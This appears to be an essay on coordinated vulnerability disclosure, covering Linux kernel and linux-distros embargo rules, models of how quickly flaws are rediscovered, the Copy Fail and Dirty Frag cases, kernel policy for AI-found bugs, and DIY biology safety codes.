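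An embargo only works if everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret, which is a good reason to keep embargoes short. Suppose that 50 people know of a flaw, and that each independently has a one in 10,000 chance per day of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then about 3% over 7 days, 7% over 14 days and 36% over 90 days. These inputs are invented, but any small daily risk adds up in the same way.

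### Two clocks

The kernel security team and linux-distros have separate embargo rules, and the main difference is when the clock starts.

| | Kernel security team | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Maintainers of the affected code and a small group of security officers | Vetted security contacts at distributions |
| When the clock starts | When a robust fix is ready | When the report reaches the list, with or without a fix |
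| Longest embargo | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | 14 days, with under 7 preferred |
| What happens at the end | The team releases the fix but keeps the report confidential unless the reporter agrees to publish it | The reporter must post on oss-security, with enough detail for others to fix the flaw |

The kernel team prefers to release a fix immediately. It will wait only to give others time to test the fix and prepare a large rollout. It does not sign non-disclosure agreements, so a company cannot use a contract to make it wait longer.

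The team's rules do not require anyone to publish the flaw. Cascardo (2022), writing on oss-security from an address at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, pointed out that a reporter may therefore never disclose it. By contrast, a finder who reports a flaw to linux-distros must publish it.

Neither deadline covers the time it takes to write a fix, so a finder who wants to limit that time has to set a separate deadline. Kernel developers had the Open vSwitch flaw for 34 days before anyone reported it to linux-distros, and the embargo rules would have allowed them to keep it for twice as long.

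The two clocks used to run at the same time, which caused trouble in 2023 over StackRot, a flaw in how the kernel manages memory. Dark Reading's *StackRot Linux Kernel Bug Has Exploit Code on the Way* identifies Ruihan Li of Peking University as the finder. Li reported the flaw on 15 June, and Solar Designer (2023), the pseudonymous administrator of linux-distros, explained in a reply on oss-security that Li had written to both groups that day. The 14-day limit therefore ran while the developers were still working on the patches, which were ready only on 28 June, a day before the limit expired.

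Solar Designer made a rare exception and allowed six more days for the fix to spread quietly and any faults in it to show up. He was later unsure whether the delay had been worth it. It probably did little harm, because many of the distributions on the list used older kernels without the flaw. Both groups now tell finders not to contact linux-distros until there is a fix, which largely explains how the list can manage with such a short deadline.

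On 5 July, Li (2023) explained the flaw and its fix in *StackRot (CVE-2023-3269)*, but withheld the complete exploit code, promising to release it by the end of the month. Li published it on 28 July, 23 days after the flaw. At the time, finders who had shared an exploit with Openwall's list had to publish it within 7 days of disclosing the flaw. This rule did not apply to Li, who had not shared the complete code. Openwall has since relaxed the rule. It now encourages finders to publish such exploits 1 to 30 days after the flaw, but allows them to withhold the exploits altogether if other people can understand the flaw without them. Openwall suggests matching the delay to the time someone else would need to write the exploit.

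This gives administrators some time to install updates before attackers have a ready-made tool, but it doesn't hide that an attack is possible. Li's first post said that Li had exploited a type of bug that, as far as Li knew, nobody had publicly exploited before. In Bostrom's terms, Li published the idea hazard but withheld the data hazard.

### How long the embargoes last

Openwall publishes the dates of every embargo on its private lists. These dates show that most reporters keep to the limit, although the volume of reports has roughly doubled. Openwall's 2025 figures cover January to July, so the table gives the same months of 2026 for comparison.

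| Period | Reports | Mean embargo (days) | Median (days) | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | 44 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 20.2 |
| January to July 2026 | 91 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 57.7 |
| January to October 2026 | 139 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 57.7 |

The typical embargo hardly changed between the two years, and the mean rose because of a few very long cases. Of the 139 embargoes in 2026, 20 lasted longer than 14 days, but 11 of those ran over by less than a day. The other nine lasted between 17 and 58 days. Without those nine, the mean for 2026 would be 6.8 days.

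Some of the nine cases look longer than they were, because Openwall counts the days until someone posts on oss-security, even if the flaw is already public elsewhere. For example, a flaw in the text-editing tool sed became public after 11 days but was not posted on oss-security until day 32. The longest case involved software that starts Linux machines. The reporter had asked for a 90-day embargo, and the public post described the report as "AI slop".

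Other cases were real breaches. In March 2026 the people handling a flaw in KVM, the kernel's system for running virtual machines, agreed on a disclosure date 19 days away and only then told linux-distros. Solar Designer (2026) acknowledged on oss-security that this broke the rules. If they had asked him, he would have told them to wait to notify the list until no more than 14 days remained. He let the date stand because so many others had already agreed to it. He also noted that no embargo since mid-2023 had lasted much more than 20 days. But in May another kernel flaw became public after nearly 50 days, although its reporter had originally planned to publish on 31 March.

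An administrator can object to a late date but can do little to enforce an earlier one, short of publishing the flaw without the others' agreement. Still, publishing the dates puts some pressure on people, and Solar Designer says breaches were sometimes much worse before mid-2023, when he tracked the statistics less closely. The figures don't measure how often someone leaked or exploited a flaw during an embargo, so they are better evidence of whether people met deadlines than of whether flaws stayed secret.

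### Why there is a deadline

Organised reporting of security flaws began without a deadline. In November 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled several thousand computers, a large share of the internet at the time. The American defence research agency DARPA responded by setting up CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passed reports to vendors privately and generally published an advisory only once there was a fix. Many people who found flaws complained that this let vendors ignore a flaw for as long as they liked.

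From 1993, people who found security flaws could post them on the Bugtraq mailing list without asking anyone. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that vendors acted quickly only when publicly embarrassed. Scott Culp of Microsoft argued against it in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which blamed people who published exploit code for helping the creators of worms such as Code Red. CERT/CC had already announced a compromise in October 2000. It would publish flaws 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

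Private reporting with a deadline gives vendors a head start on attackers and pushes them to fix the flaw before that head start ends. Volunteers can also leave reports untouched. Stanley (2023), who coordinates vulnerability reports for a large open-source project, recalled on oss-security that some privately reported flaws had gone unfixed, or even uninvestigated, for years before the project set a limit. The project now allows about 90 days, and in rare cases adds a week or two if people are actively working on a fix.

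Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline when it started in 2014. In January 2015, when the 90 days ran out on a Windows flaw, it published the flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft said that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. The next month, Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way. If the finder extends a deadline whenever a vendor asks, vendors have no reason to hurry, but a completely rigid deadline will sometimes expose users just before a fix arrives.

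In 2021 Project Zero also began giving users time to install patches. If a vendor fixes a flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero now waits another 30 days before it publishes the details. According to the security company Penligent, the deadline is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already using, with a 3-day grace period in some cases.

Under its latest change, which it began as a trial in July 2025, Project Zero makes part of each report public about a week after reporting the flaw. It publishes the name of the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire, but keeps the technical details private. It aims to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they often ship a fix long after the original developer has written it.

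Announcing that a product has an unfixed flaw is a mild attention hazard, and the linux-distros rules forbid it. Such an announcement probably reveals little about a large product, since attackers can assume it has unfixed flaws anyway. It could reveal much more about a small library, where there is less code to search.

Some open-source projects have recently shortened their deadlines, largely because AI tools now find flaws quickly. CPANSec's *Long embargos are becoming short disclosure delays* reports that the security group for CPAN, the main archive of Perl code, cut its default deadline from 28 days to 14 after a meeting in April 2026. GNOME (2026), which makes a widely used Linux desktop, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August onward.

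### Whether publication speeds up patching

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues tested the main argument for deadlines. They used records of flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to measure how long each vendor took to release a patch. Some flaws had become public before there was a patch, and others had not. The researchers estimated how publication changes the chance that a vendor who has not yet patched a flaw will do so at any given moment.

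They found that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to patch it on any given day. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a private flaw, half of such flaws will have a patch after about 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half will have one after about 27 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source vendors.

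This is fairly good evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors, but it is observational, and flaws that become public early may be ones that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway. The data are from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common. The estimate measures the effect of publishing a flaw, while a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication.

Project Zero's record is more recent and involves that threat directly. In 2022, it said that vendors had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. It is unclear how much of this drop was due to the deadline, because vendors were improving their security in other ways over the same period and Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline.

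Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attack data in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* and found that when a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. The likely reason is that a patch shows attackers what was wrong, so faster patching does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. This supports warning distributions in advance, so that users can get the update on the day the flaw becomes widely known.

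### The burden on unpaid maintainers

A company can respond to a deadline by moving engineers onto the problem, which a volunteer with a day job usually can't do. Most open-source maintainers are unpaid, according to Tidelift's survey. In June 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, the volunteer maintainer of libxml2, announced that he would no longer accept embargoes. The library reads XML files, and companies including Apple and Google build it into their products. Wellnhofer said he was spending several hours a week on security reports from outsiders. He would now treat them like any other bug report, making them public immediately and fixing the bugs when he had time.

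He also objected to the extra work an embargo creates. A maintainer has to discuss the flaw in private, agree on a date and prepare a release for that day, often for the benefit of companies that pay nothing. Public bug reports involve much less of this work, and anyone can help with them.

The usual objection is that publishing a serious flaw before anyone has fixed it saves the maintainer time but gives attackers a head start on everyone who runs the software. Some maintainers also find immediate publication more stressful than an embargo. GNOME considered publishing at once but decided against it because maintainers might feel pressed to produce an urgent fix. With a deadline, the report eventually becomes public and somebody else may take it up, but volunteers are not obliged to do anything.

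GNOME's experience supports much of this reply, but it also suggests that deadlines don't make volunteers work faster. Almost all of its maintainers either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or never fix it. When they never fixed it, the 90-day embargo only delayed help from other people. Contributors who don't normally maintain a project sometimes try to fix a flaw after it becomes public and gets a CVE number, its entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. For volunteers, the pressure that Arora and colleagues measured may therefore matter less than the chance to get help from others.

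This is a reason for a short embargo, and perhaps for flexibility about its length. But when Coopersmith (2026) told oss-security about GNOME's new limit, Sebastian Pipping, who maintains another XML library, Expat, replied that he hoped other projects would not copy it. A volunteer can easily be ill or on holiday for most of a month. Some CPAN authors also disliked their new 14-day limit, but CPANSec treats it as a default and gives more time to maintainers who ask. That seems reasonable for volunteers, provided someone is working on the fix.

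Distributions can also take over some of the work when a maintainer refuses embargoes. In June 2026, a year after Wellnhofer's announcement, linux-distros handled a libxml2 flaw under a 14-day embargo. The flaw affected only versions older than 2.11, so distributions that still shipped those versions most needed to act. This is harder when a flaw affects the current version, because distributions would need to write a fix themselves or persuade the maintainer to keep the flaw quiet.

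Private reporting also needs someone to run it. At GNOME, one person had tracked security reports since November 2020, with support from the software company Red Hat. They updated a wiki page, published reports when their deadlines passed and requested CVE numbers. The job was not a huge amount of work, but in the post announcing the 30-day deadline, they also said they planned to stop taking on new reports in November 2026. Nobody else was doing the job at the time.

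## When others find the same flaw during the embargo

An embargo protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw. Vetting the people who receive reports makes leaks less likely, but it cannot prevent rediscovery, in which an outsider finds the same flaw independently. When rediscovery was slow, a 90-day deadline carried little risk. AI tools have made rediscovery much faster in some projects, and in 2026 open-source developers began to argue about whether embargoes are still worthwhile.

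### A model of rediscovery

Suppose that other people rediscover half of all flaws of a certain kind within h days. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, the chance that someone has rediscovered a given flaw by day t is

1 − 2^(−t/h).

Half of the flaws are still secret after one half-life, h, and a quarter after two. The half-lives in this table are illustrative.

| Half-life | 7-day embargo | 14-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
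|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| 30 days | 15% | 28% | 50% | 88% |
| One week | 50% | 75% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If the half-life of an undiscovered flaw is a year, meaning that others find half of such flaws in that time, an embargo of either 14 or 90 days will probably hold. If the half-life is a week, most 14-day embargoes fail and a 90-day embargo is close to pointless.

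The model depends on two doubtful assumptions, that finders work independently and that nothing happens during the embargo to make the flaw easier to find. Researchers read the same news and use the same tools, so one announcement can send many of them to the same piece of code. A public patch also shows them where to look.

Rediscovery is also less dangerous when the second finder reports the flaw too. Suppose rediscoveries arrive at a constant rate, with a half-life of one week, but only one finder in 20 is an attacker. The half-life for discovery by an attacker is then 20 weeks. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw is about 7% within 14 days and about 36% within 90 days. Nobody knows the real proportion of attackers, because they don't report the flaws they find.

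### Measured rates

Two studies from 2017 put the half-life at several years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret. Outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year. In the model, this corresponds to a half-life of about 12 years and a risk of 1% to 2% over 90 days.

Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found at least twice within a year, which implies a half-life of three to four years. The two studies probably differ because the RAND exploits came from skilled specialists who wanted flaws that would last, while the Harvard data included many flaws that were easier to find.

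For Android, the Harvard researchers found that the share of duplicates reached about 14% after 60 days and 20% after 90, but only slightly more after 120. If the chance of rediscovery were the same every day, the share would have reached about 26% by day 120. Some flaws seem easy enough that several people find them almost at once, while others stay hidden for years. An average half-life can therefore be badly wrong for a particular flaw.

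AI tools have since changed how people look for flaws. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026) reports that when Google's Project Zero tested language models in 2024, the models could find real flaws in small benchmark problems but needed a lot of guidance. The same edition carried an article called "A flood of useful security reports". A month later, Torvalds wrote that the kernel's security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes his message, in which he also complained that developers spent their time forwarding reports or pointing out that they had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

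These accounts are good evidence that duplicates are now common in the Linux kernel, but the developers give no percentage, so we can't calculate a half-life from them. Some of the apparent rediscoveries may also not be independent. In a thread that Obenour (2026) quotes in *Linux kernel*, one participant suspected that a group called V12 had "rediscovered" a flaw by reading another researcher's public post, which included an exploit. V12 had not answered.

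### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that became public in April 2026, was kept secret for weeks, but most users still had no time to prepare. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine alter the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory, including programs that run with full administrative rights. Nothing on the disk changed, so an investigator who later examined it would find the original files.

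Theori found the flaw with Xint Code, its AI tool for auditing software. Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, suspected that a certain way of passing file data to the kernel's encryption code might hide a class of flaws. The tool then searched all of that code in about an hour, according to Xint Code.

The disclosure timeline published by Xint Code (2026) begins on 23 March, when Theori told the kernel security team about the flaw. Developers proposed patches two days later, and the fix entered the main kernel on 1 April. The flaw got its CVE number, CVE-2026-31431, on 22 April. On 29 April Theori published the flaw with a working exploit, before major distributions had an update for their users.

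Distributions could in principle have noticed the flaw four days earlier. On 25 April a kernel developer added severity scores to a batch of CVE entries, including the one for Copy Fail. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, counted 168 entries scored that day. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. A security team that worked down the list from the highest score would have handled many other flaws first.

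The written reasoning behind the score was no more helpful. It discussed possible forgery of encrypted data and kernel crashes but did not mention that a short script could take over almost any Linux machine. This is the weakness of using a severity score as a warning. The score was high but useless for deciding what to fix that week, because it did not show that an exploit existed or that its owners would soon publish it.

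Theori claimed in its FAQ that it had held the exploit for a month "while distros prepared patches" and that the major builds were out. Its announcement, Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, gave a different reason for publishing it, which was to let defenders test their systems and check vendors' patches. That is a reasonable use once patches exist. Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows was also vulnerable, even with every update installed, and NewMaxx (2026), in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Public PoC for Linux Kernel LPE*, reported that Microsoft planned to ship its fix on 12 May. By 4 May the American cybersecurity agency CISA had already added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

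### Who was to blame

Theori and the kernel security team both knew how serious the flaw was, but neither told linux-distros, the private list for distributions. Almost everyone who commented accepted this account, but they disagreed about whose job it had been to tell the list.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, blamed the distributions. He pointed out that Copy Fail was one of the few CVE entries for which his team had provided a score, and found it confusing that people had ignored it. When a critic called the kernel's disclosure process opaque and hostile, Kroah-Hartman asked whether it was hostile to distributions "that do not follow the stable kernel releases". A distribution that promptly adopts every stable kernel gets such fixes without knowing which ones matter. Many large distributions instead keep an older kernel and copy selected fixes into it, which works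 only if they know which fixes to select.

Others blamed Theori. In *So copyfail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing*, the security analyst Will Dormann (posting as wdormann) said the company appeared to have contacted only the kernel developers and skipped the usual step of telling the major distributions. He also blamed the kernel developers for giving nearly every bug a CVE number, which made the dangerous ones hard to pick out.

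Brian Pak of Theori answered that the company had given the kernel security team a fully working exploit with its report, and had learned only later that the team does not automatically pass such details on. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) used Pak's statement to criticise the kernel developers. Their security team had known the impact from the start, and a message on a public kernel list had mentioned exposure of the in-memory file copies as early as 27 March. In defence, Kroah-Hartman said that the people who assign CVE numbers had not known that anyone was about to release a trivial exploit, and that nobody was obliged to tell them.

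Solar Designer, who runs linux-distros, spread the blame more widely. He thought the kernel team should have warned the list directly about a week before publication. But that decision was partly Theori's, and he admitted that the two groups' rules discourage finders from contacting both. In March 2026 the security company Qualys had stopped using linux-distros for kernel flaws for this reason, even though it found that the distributions had tested its patches thoroughly and benefited from the notice.

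Solar Designer's explanation is the most convincing, because it accounts for how each group could follow its own procedure and still leave users unprepared. The fix had been public for four weeks, so attackers who read patches had a chance to find the flaw before most distributions knew they needed to fix it. There is no public evidence that an attacker found the flaw in the 37 days between the report and its publication. In the model, the risk of rediscovery over that period would be 7% with a half-life of a year and 97% with a half-life of a week. Such a risk is worth taking if somebody uses the time to prepare an update, but most of the time was wasted for distributions that nobody had warned.

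### Dirty Frag

The next serious case, Dirty Frag, followed immediately. It is a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code that also let an ordinary user take over a machine by altering files in memory. Hyunwoo Kim reported them to the kernel security team on 29 and 30 April. According to the timeline in Laovakul and Pawanawiwat's *Dirty Frag*, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw nine hours after the second report and included a way to reproduce it.

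This is a clear example of rediscovery, but it may not be typical. Both reports of that flaw arrived within about a day of the Copy Fail announcement, which had drawn attention to this type of bug. In the announcement, Theori also said that the same scan had found other serious flaws, which were still private, and referred readers to the prompt it had given the tool. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, because people with similar tools could infer that another search was likely to find something. It is not known whether the announcement influenced Kim or Chen.

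Kernel developers review patches on public mailing lists, so the proposed fixes were visible from the day of each report. In the discussion, developers named the vulnerable functions and described their flaws. Kim warned linux-distros only on 7 May, after the networking developers had merged the fix for the first flaw into their code, and set publication for 12 May. This followed the rule that finders should wait for a fix before contacting distributions. It also meant the description had been public for a week before distributions heard about it.

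The five-day embargo lasted less than a day. A researcher called SiCk, who had no contact with the people under embargo, saw that another researcher, Brad Spengler, had publicly described the new fix as being in the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk worked out the flaw from the fix and published an exploit on 7 May. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) explains this to correct the impression that someone had leaked the secret, and apologises to Kim. "There was no magic involved," SiCk said, as quoted in Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*.

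Kim had agreed in advance to release everything if a third party published the flaw. After consulting the maintainers, he published his full description and a working exploit that combined both flaws. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches or temporary protections by 8 May, while several other distributions were still preparing theirs. The second flaw still had no fix in the main kernel. Administrators who had disabled one kernel module to block Copy Fail were not protected from Dirty Frag, which used different modules.

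Laovakul and Pawanawiwat argue that once one exploit was out, full publication was the less bad option, because defenders could work from a reliable account instead of piecing the details together. This seems right for the first flaw but is less clear for the second, which SiCk's exploit did not use and which nobody could yet patch. A narrower agreement might have released the details of the first flaw and kept the second private for a few more days, although The Record notes that neither flaw was reliable enough for an attack by itself.

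Kim reported on 13 May that the fix had accidentally made another flaw, known as Fragnesia, reachable for about nine days. But Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, noticed that Fragnesia's finders listed kernels from before the fix as affected too. If Kim was right, some of the people who updated fastest were briefly exposed to Fragnesia.

SiCk found the flaw by reading its fix, so Dirty Frag's embargo did not fail through rediscovery in the strict sense, though the difference hardly matters to a defender. Kim dated the fix to 5 May, so SiCk turned it into an exploit in about two days at most. James (2026), replying in the same thread, thought the episode important because it showed how quickly people now get from a fix to an attack. If somebody is watching the code, an embargo that continues after the fix is public therefore protects users for a few days at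 best.

### The kernel's rule for AI-assisted finds

On 6 May, the day before Dirty Frag became public, Torvalds proposed that the kernel treat any security bug found by AI as public. He argued that a bug someone can find with more or less standard AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret, though he admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced him. After two months of duplicate reports, Kroah-Hartman agreed with the proposal (exchange in Tarreau, 2026, in *Documentation*).

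Kroah-Hartman had another reason. He believed that AI companies train on their models' output, so a bug that a model finds for one user may later appear in its answers to another. This argument is weaker than the one from duplicates, because some business contracts rule out such training, and even where it happens, the information takes time to reach a new model.

Willy Tarreau turned the proposal into rules, which the developers merged in May during work on Linux 7.1. Under these rules, people who find a flaw without AI still report it privately, while those who used AI write to the maintainers and public mailing lists. The public report mentions that a reproducer exists but doesn't include it, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The Linux kernel documentation also now reserves the security list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

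Public reporting should reduce duplicates, because people outside a private list can't see what others have already sent to it, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* points out. It also brings in more people to write and test the fix. Withholding the reproducer is meant to deny unskilled attackers a ready-made tool. How much this helps depends on how long it takes to write another reproducer from the bug report, and Tarreau himself noted that AI tools are good at writing them.

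Theori found Copy Fail with AI assistance, so under the new rule it would have described the flaw on a public list on 23 March. Distributions could have known about the flaw 37 days before the exploit came out, but attackers would have had nine days before the fix entered the main kernel and longer before most users received it. If attackers needed only a day or two to write an exploit, as with Dirty Frag, users would have been in danger earlier than they were. The rule is easier to defend for the many minor bugs that several people report each week than for a rare flaw that gives full control of most Linux machines.

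The rule also relies on finders to disclose that they used an AI tool. A finder who wants a private process can leave this out, and the kernel developers have no dependable way to check. The rule has not ended kernel embargoes either, as the Open vSwitch case showed a month later.

### GNOME's shorter deadline

GNOME cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 in response to the same flood of AI-generated reports, but the new deadline applies whether or not the finder used AI. GNOME explains that reporters rarely disclose their use of AI, that guessing is unpleasant and sometimes wrong, and that reports made without AI are now too unusual to justify a separate process.

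In the model, shortening the embargo helps most at intermediate half-lives. If the half-life is 30 days, it reduces the risk of rediscovery from 88% to 50%. With a half-life of a week, the risk is still 95%, and with a half-life of a year, it was only 16% under the old embargo. But GNOME's case for the change doesn't depend much on rediscovery, because its maintainers seldom used the last two months of the old embargo.

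GNOME, which had rejected immediate publication for its own projects, called the kernel's policy "pretty extreme". The kernel has many paid developers, and several companies watch its mailing lists. A typical GNOME component may have one volunteer, and a month of privacy can let that person plan a release instead of spending a weekend rushing out a fix.

### Can embargoes survive?

Stanley, the vulnerability coordinator, had raised the question with other maintainers on 28 April, a day before Copy Fail became public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

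His next message described the problems the embargoes were causing. There were so many private reports that his colleagues made mistakes and broke embargoes by accident, before distributions had received enough warning. Developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to save time. He added that a much larger group could help if the reports were public. A project that tries to keep everything secret may keep secrets less well, because handling so many private reports leads to mistakes.

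Stanley's colleagues gave him several reasons to continue using embargoes. AI companies promise some business customers not to learn from their data. New information takes roughly six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day limit. The tools are also slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with them is rather like saying that anyone could find one with enough time and money. Stanley did not fully trust the first two points. He decided for the time being to keep embargoes for cases that needed them and to ask colleagues to be careful with public AI services.

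The point about cost is the weakest of these for well-known software. Many companies and researchers already pay to scan the kernel, and the audit that found Copy Fail took about an hour. The point is much stronger for a small library. Suppose 100 people are independently scanning the kernel and together produce a half-life of one week. If only two equally capable people are scanning a small library of similar difficulty, its half-life is 50 weeks. The chance of someone else finding the flaw during a 14-day embargo would then be about 3%, compared with 75% for the kernel.

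Sudden publication also hurts small projects more. They may have no one available to write a patch and no distribution contact waiting for it. Tarreau worried that an intimidating AI-written report could be painful for a kernel maintainer who had never received one, and the same must apply to someone who maintains a whole project alone. Immediate publication would do little to protect such a project from others who find the same flaw, who may not exist, and would reveal to attackers a flaw that could stay unpatched for weeks.

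The number of reports a project receives is only a rough guide to how many people are looking for flaws in it, because attackers choose what to scan. A small library used in thousands of products is an attractive target, and a scan that takes little effort may be worthwhile to an attacker even if no friendly researcher has thought of running one.

Still, duplicate reports are the best evidence most maintainers will have. One contributor to Stanley's thread, writing from a company's sales address, doubted that duplicates were common, since no project had called any of a dozen or so reports a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, preferred to believe the people who manage the reports. He suggested treating a duplicate as a signal to end the embargo and fix the flaw faster, because it shows that the flaw is easy to find and the next finder might be an attacker.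 This seems better than deciding by whether the first finder used AI, because it relies on evidence about the particular flaw and works even if reporters conceal their methods.

A project can also use duplicate reports to set its usual deadline. If it keeps 40 flaws private for 14 days and receives a second independent report of 10 of them during that time, the estimated half-life of a private flaw is about 34 days. A flaw would have an 84% chance of being rediscovered during a 90-day embargo and a 25% chance during a two-week embargo. The estimate doesn't count people who find a flaw and don't report it, so the true half-life is probably shorter. Projects would also need to exclude copies of public posts from the count, which the V12 case shows can be difficult.

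### Findings that AI tools can reproduce

The same reasoning applies to any finding that someone else could reproduce by giving a similar tool a similar instruction. Whether it stays secret depends less on the finder's silence than on how many people have the tool and think to use it in the right place. For Copy Fail, the scarce part was Lee's idea about where to look. So the prompt and the general type of flaw may deserve as much care as the exploit, at least while related flaws are still private.

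Fast rediscovery is a reason to publish early only if publication helps someone build a defence, as it usually does for software. If AI tools made it easy to reproduce a dangerous method in biology, silence would protect people for less time, but publishing the method would still help attackers and might help defenders very little. The better response would be to warn the people who can act and use the remaining time.

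How soon others find the same flaw also depends on who has access to the tool. Torvalds limited his argument to more or less standard AI tools and excluded special hardware and nation-state resources. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret for months, until a comparable model becomes public and many people can run the same search. For such a flaw, the expected release date of a comparable model is a more sensible deadline than a fixed number of days.

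## Codes, peer advice and supplier checks in DIY biology

Private reporting with a deadline is of little use to DIY biologists because a dangerous biological method rarely has a quick fix. They try to limit harm earlier by discouraging dangerous experiments, reviewing projects before they start, and relying on DNA suppliers to check what people order. Most of these measures are meant to prevent accidents or keep materials from the wrong people, and few help someone who already has a dangerous result decide whether to publish it.

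### The 2011 codes of ethics

In May 2011, delegates from five European countries met at the London School of Economics to draft a code of ethics for DIY biology. North American groups wrote their own in San Francisco that July. DIYbio.org, the movement's main online hub, organised both meetings with the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington. The delegates debated the codes for a few days and never meant every DIY biologist to adopt them, according to Kuiken in *Biology Without Borders* (2020).

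The North American code has seven principles and the European code ten, each about a line long. *DIYbio Code of Ethics* reproduces both texts. In each, the entire safety principle is "Adopt safe practices". Both codes also limit biotechnology to peaceful purposes. The Europeans added a promise to remain accountable for upholding the code but assigned nobody to enforce it. Neither group has formally revised its code.

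Both codes commit members to transparency and to sharing ideas, knowledge and data, with no exception for dangerous results. Because the codes don't rank transparency against safety, a member who found a way to make a virus more harmful could use them to justify either publishing the method or withholding it.

Openness can also make people safer, because others can notice a reckless experiment only if they know about it. A biologist could tell colleagues what they are working on, and with what precautions, without publishing instructions. The 2011 codes do not make this distinction. An international meeting of community biologists came closer in 2019, when it adopted twelve principles in the form of questions. The question on transparency is how members can stay honest about their failures.

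The movement's most practical guidance is a 260-page biosafety handbook, which community biologists launched in 2020 as a shared online document. As of 2023 it had no specific recommendations for newer gene-editing techniques such as CRISPR, according to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*. It also gave no guidance on whether someone who learns of another person's dangerous experiment should tell the authorities.

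### Ask a Biosafety Expert

In January 2013 DIYbio.org began to offer free advice from professional biosafety officers. Anyone could submit a question online. The organisation passed each question to a committee of volunteers, some of whom drafted a reply. It then published the approved answer and emailed the person who had asked. *How It Works*, the service's description, warned that the committee might not answer every question.

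The first answer went to the BioCurious laboratory, where some members had built a printer for living cells. The laboratory had refused to let them use mammalian cells, which can carry human pathogens, and wanted to know whether amphibian or reptile cells would be safe. A biosafety officer replied that the members could use these cells at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four containment levels, if they wore gloves and disinfected the printer with diluted bleach.

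Jason Bobe, a co-founder of DIYbio.org, posted updates on the service in a mailing-list thread. The service started with three experts and soon had a backlog. By February 2014 it had 14, who answered six questions over the next few weeks (Bobe, 2013, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*). DIYbio.org does not seem to have published a total, but these numbers suggest dozens of questions a year at most.

Some members didn't trust DIYbio.org's *Ask a Biosafety Expert* service. In *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (2014), Marc Juul said he appreciated it but worried that it could bring people "a visit from the authorities" because it was not anonymous. DIYbio.org had made contact details optional but said it could not guarantee complete anonymity. More anonymity would also have made the advice worse. DIYbio.org explained in the closing notice on the service's page that the experts often knew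 little about the asker's workspace, which mattered a lot.

The service, in which experts gave free advice, ended because of the cost of liability insurance, according to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*. It needed the insurance in case someone was hurt following the advice. Kuiken likewise found that such a programme needs insurance and will struggle to get it without dedicated funding.

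The service was also poorly suited to hazardous findings, because it published its answers. The committee could decline to answer a dangerous question, but it had no stated procedure for advising someone confidentially.

### House rules in community laboratories

Community laboratories have more power than an advice service because they control the equipment. BioCurious requires members to submit every project and protocol to its safety committee and to declare all reagents (chemicals and biological materials) before bringing them in. Members may not inject anything into people or take genetically modified material out of the laboratory where they made it. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, the committee also reviews requests to use organisms not on an approved list and can change or reject an experiment.

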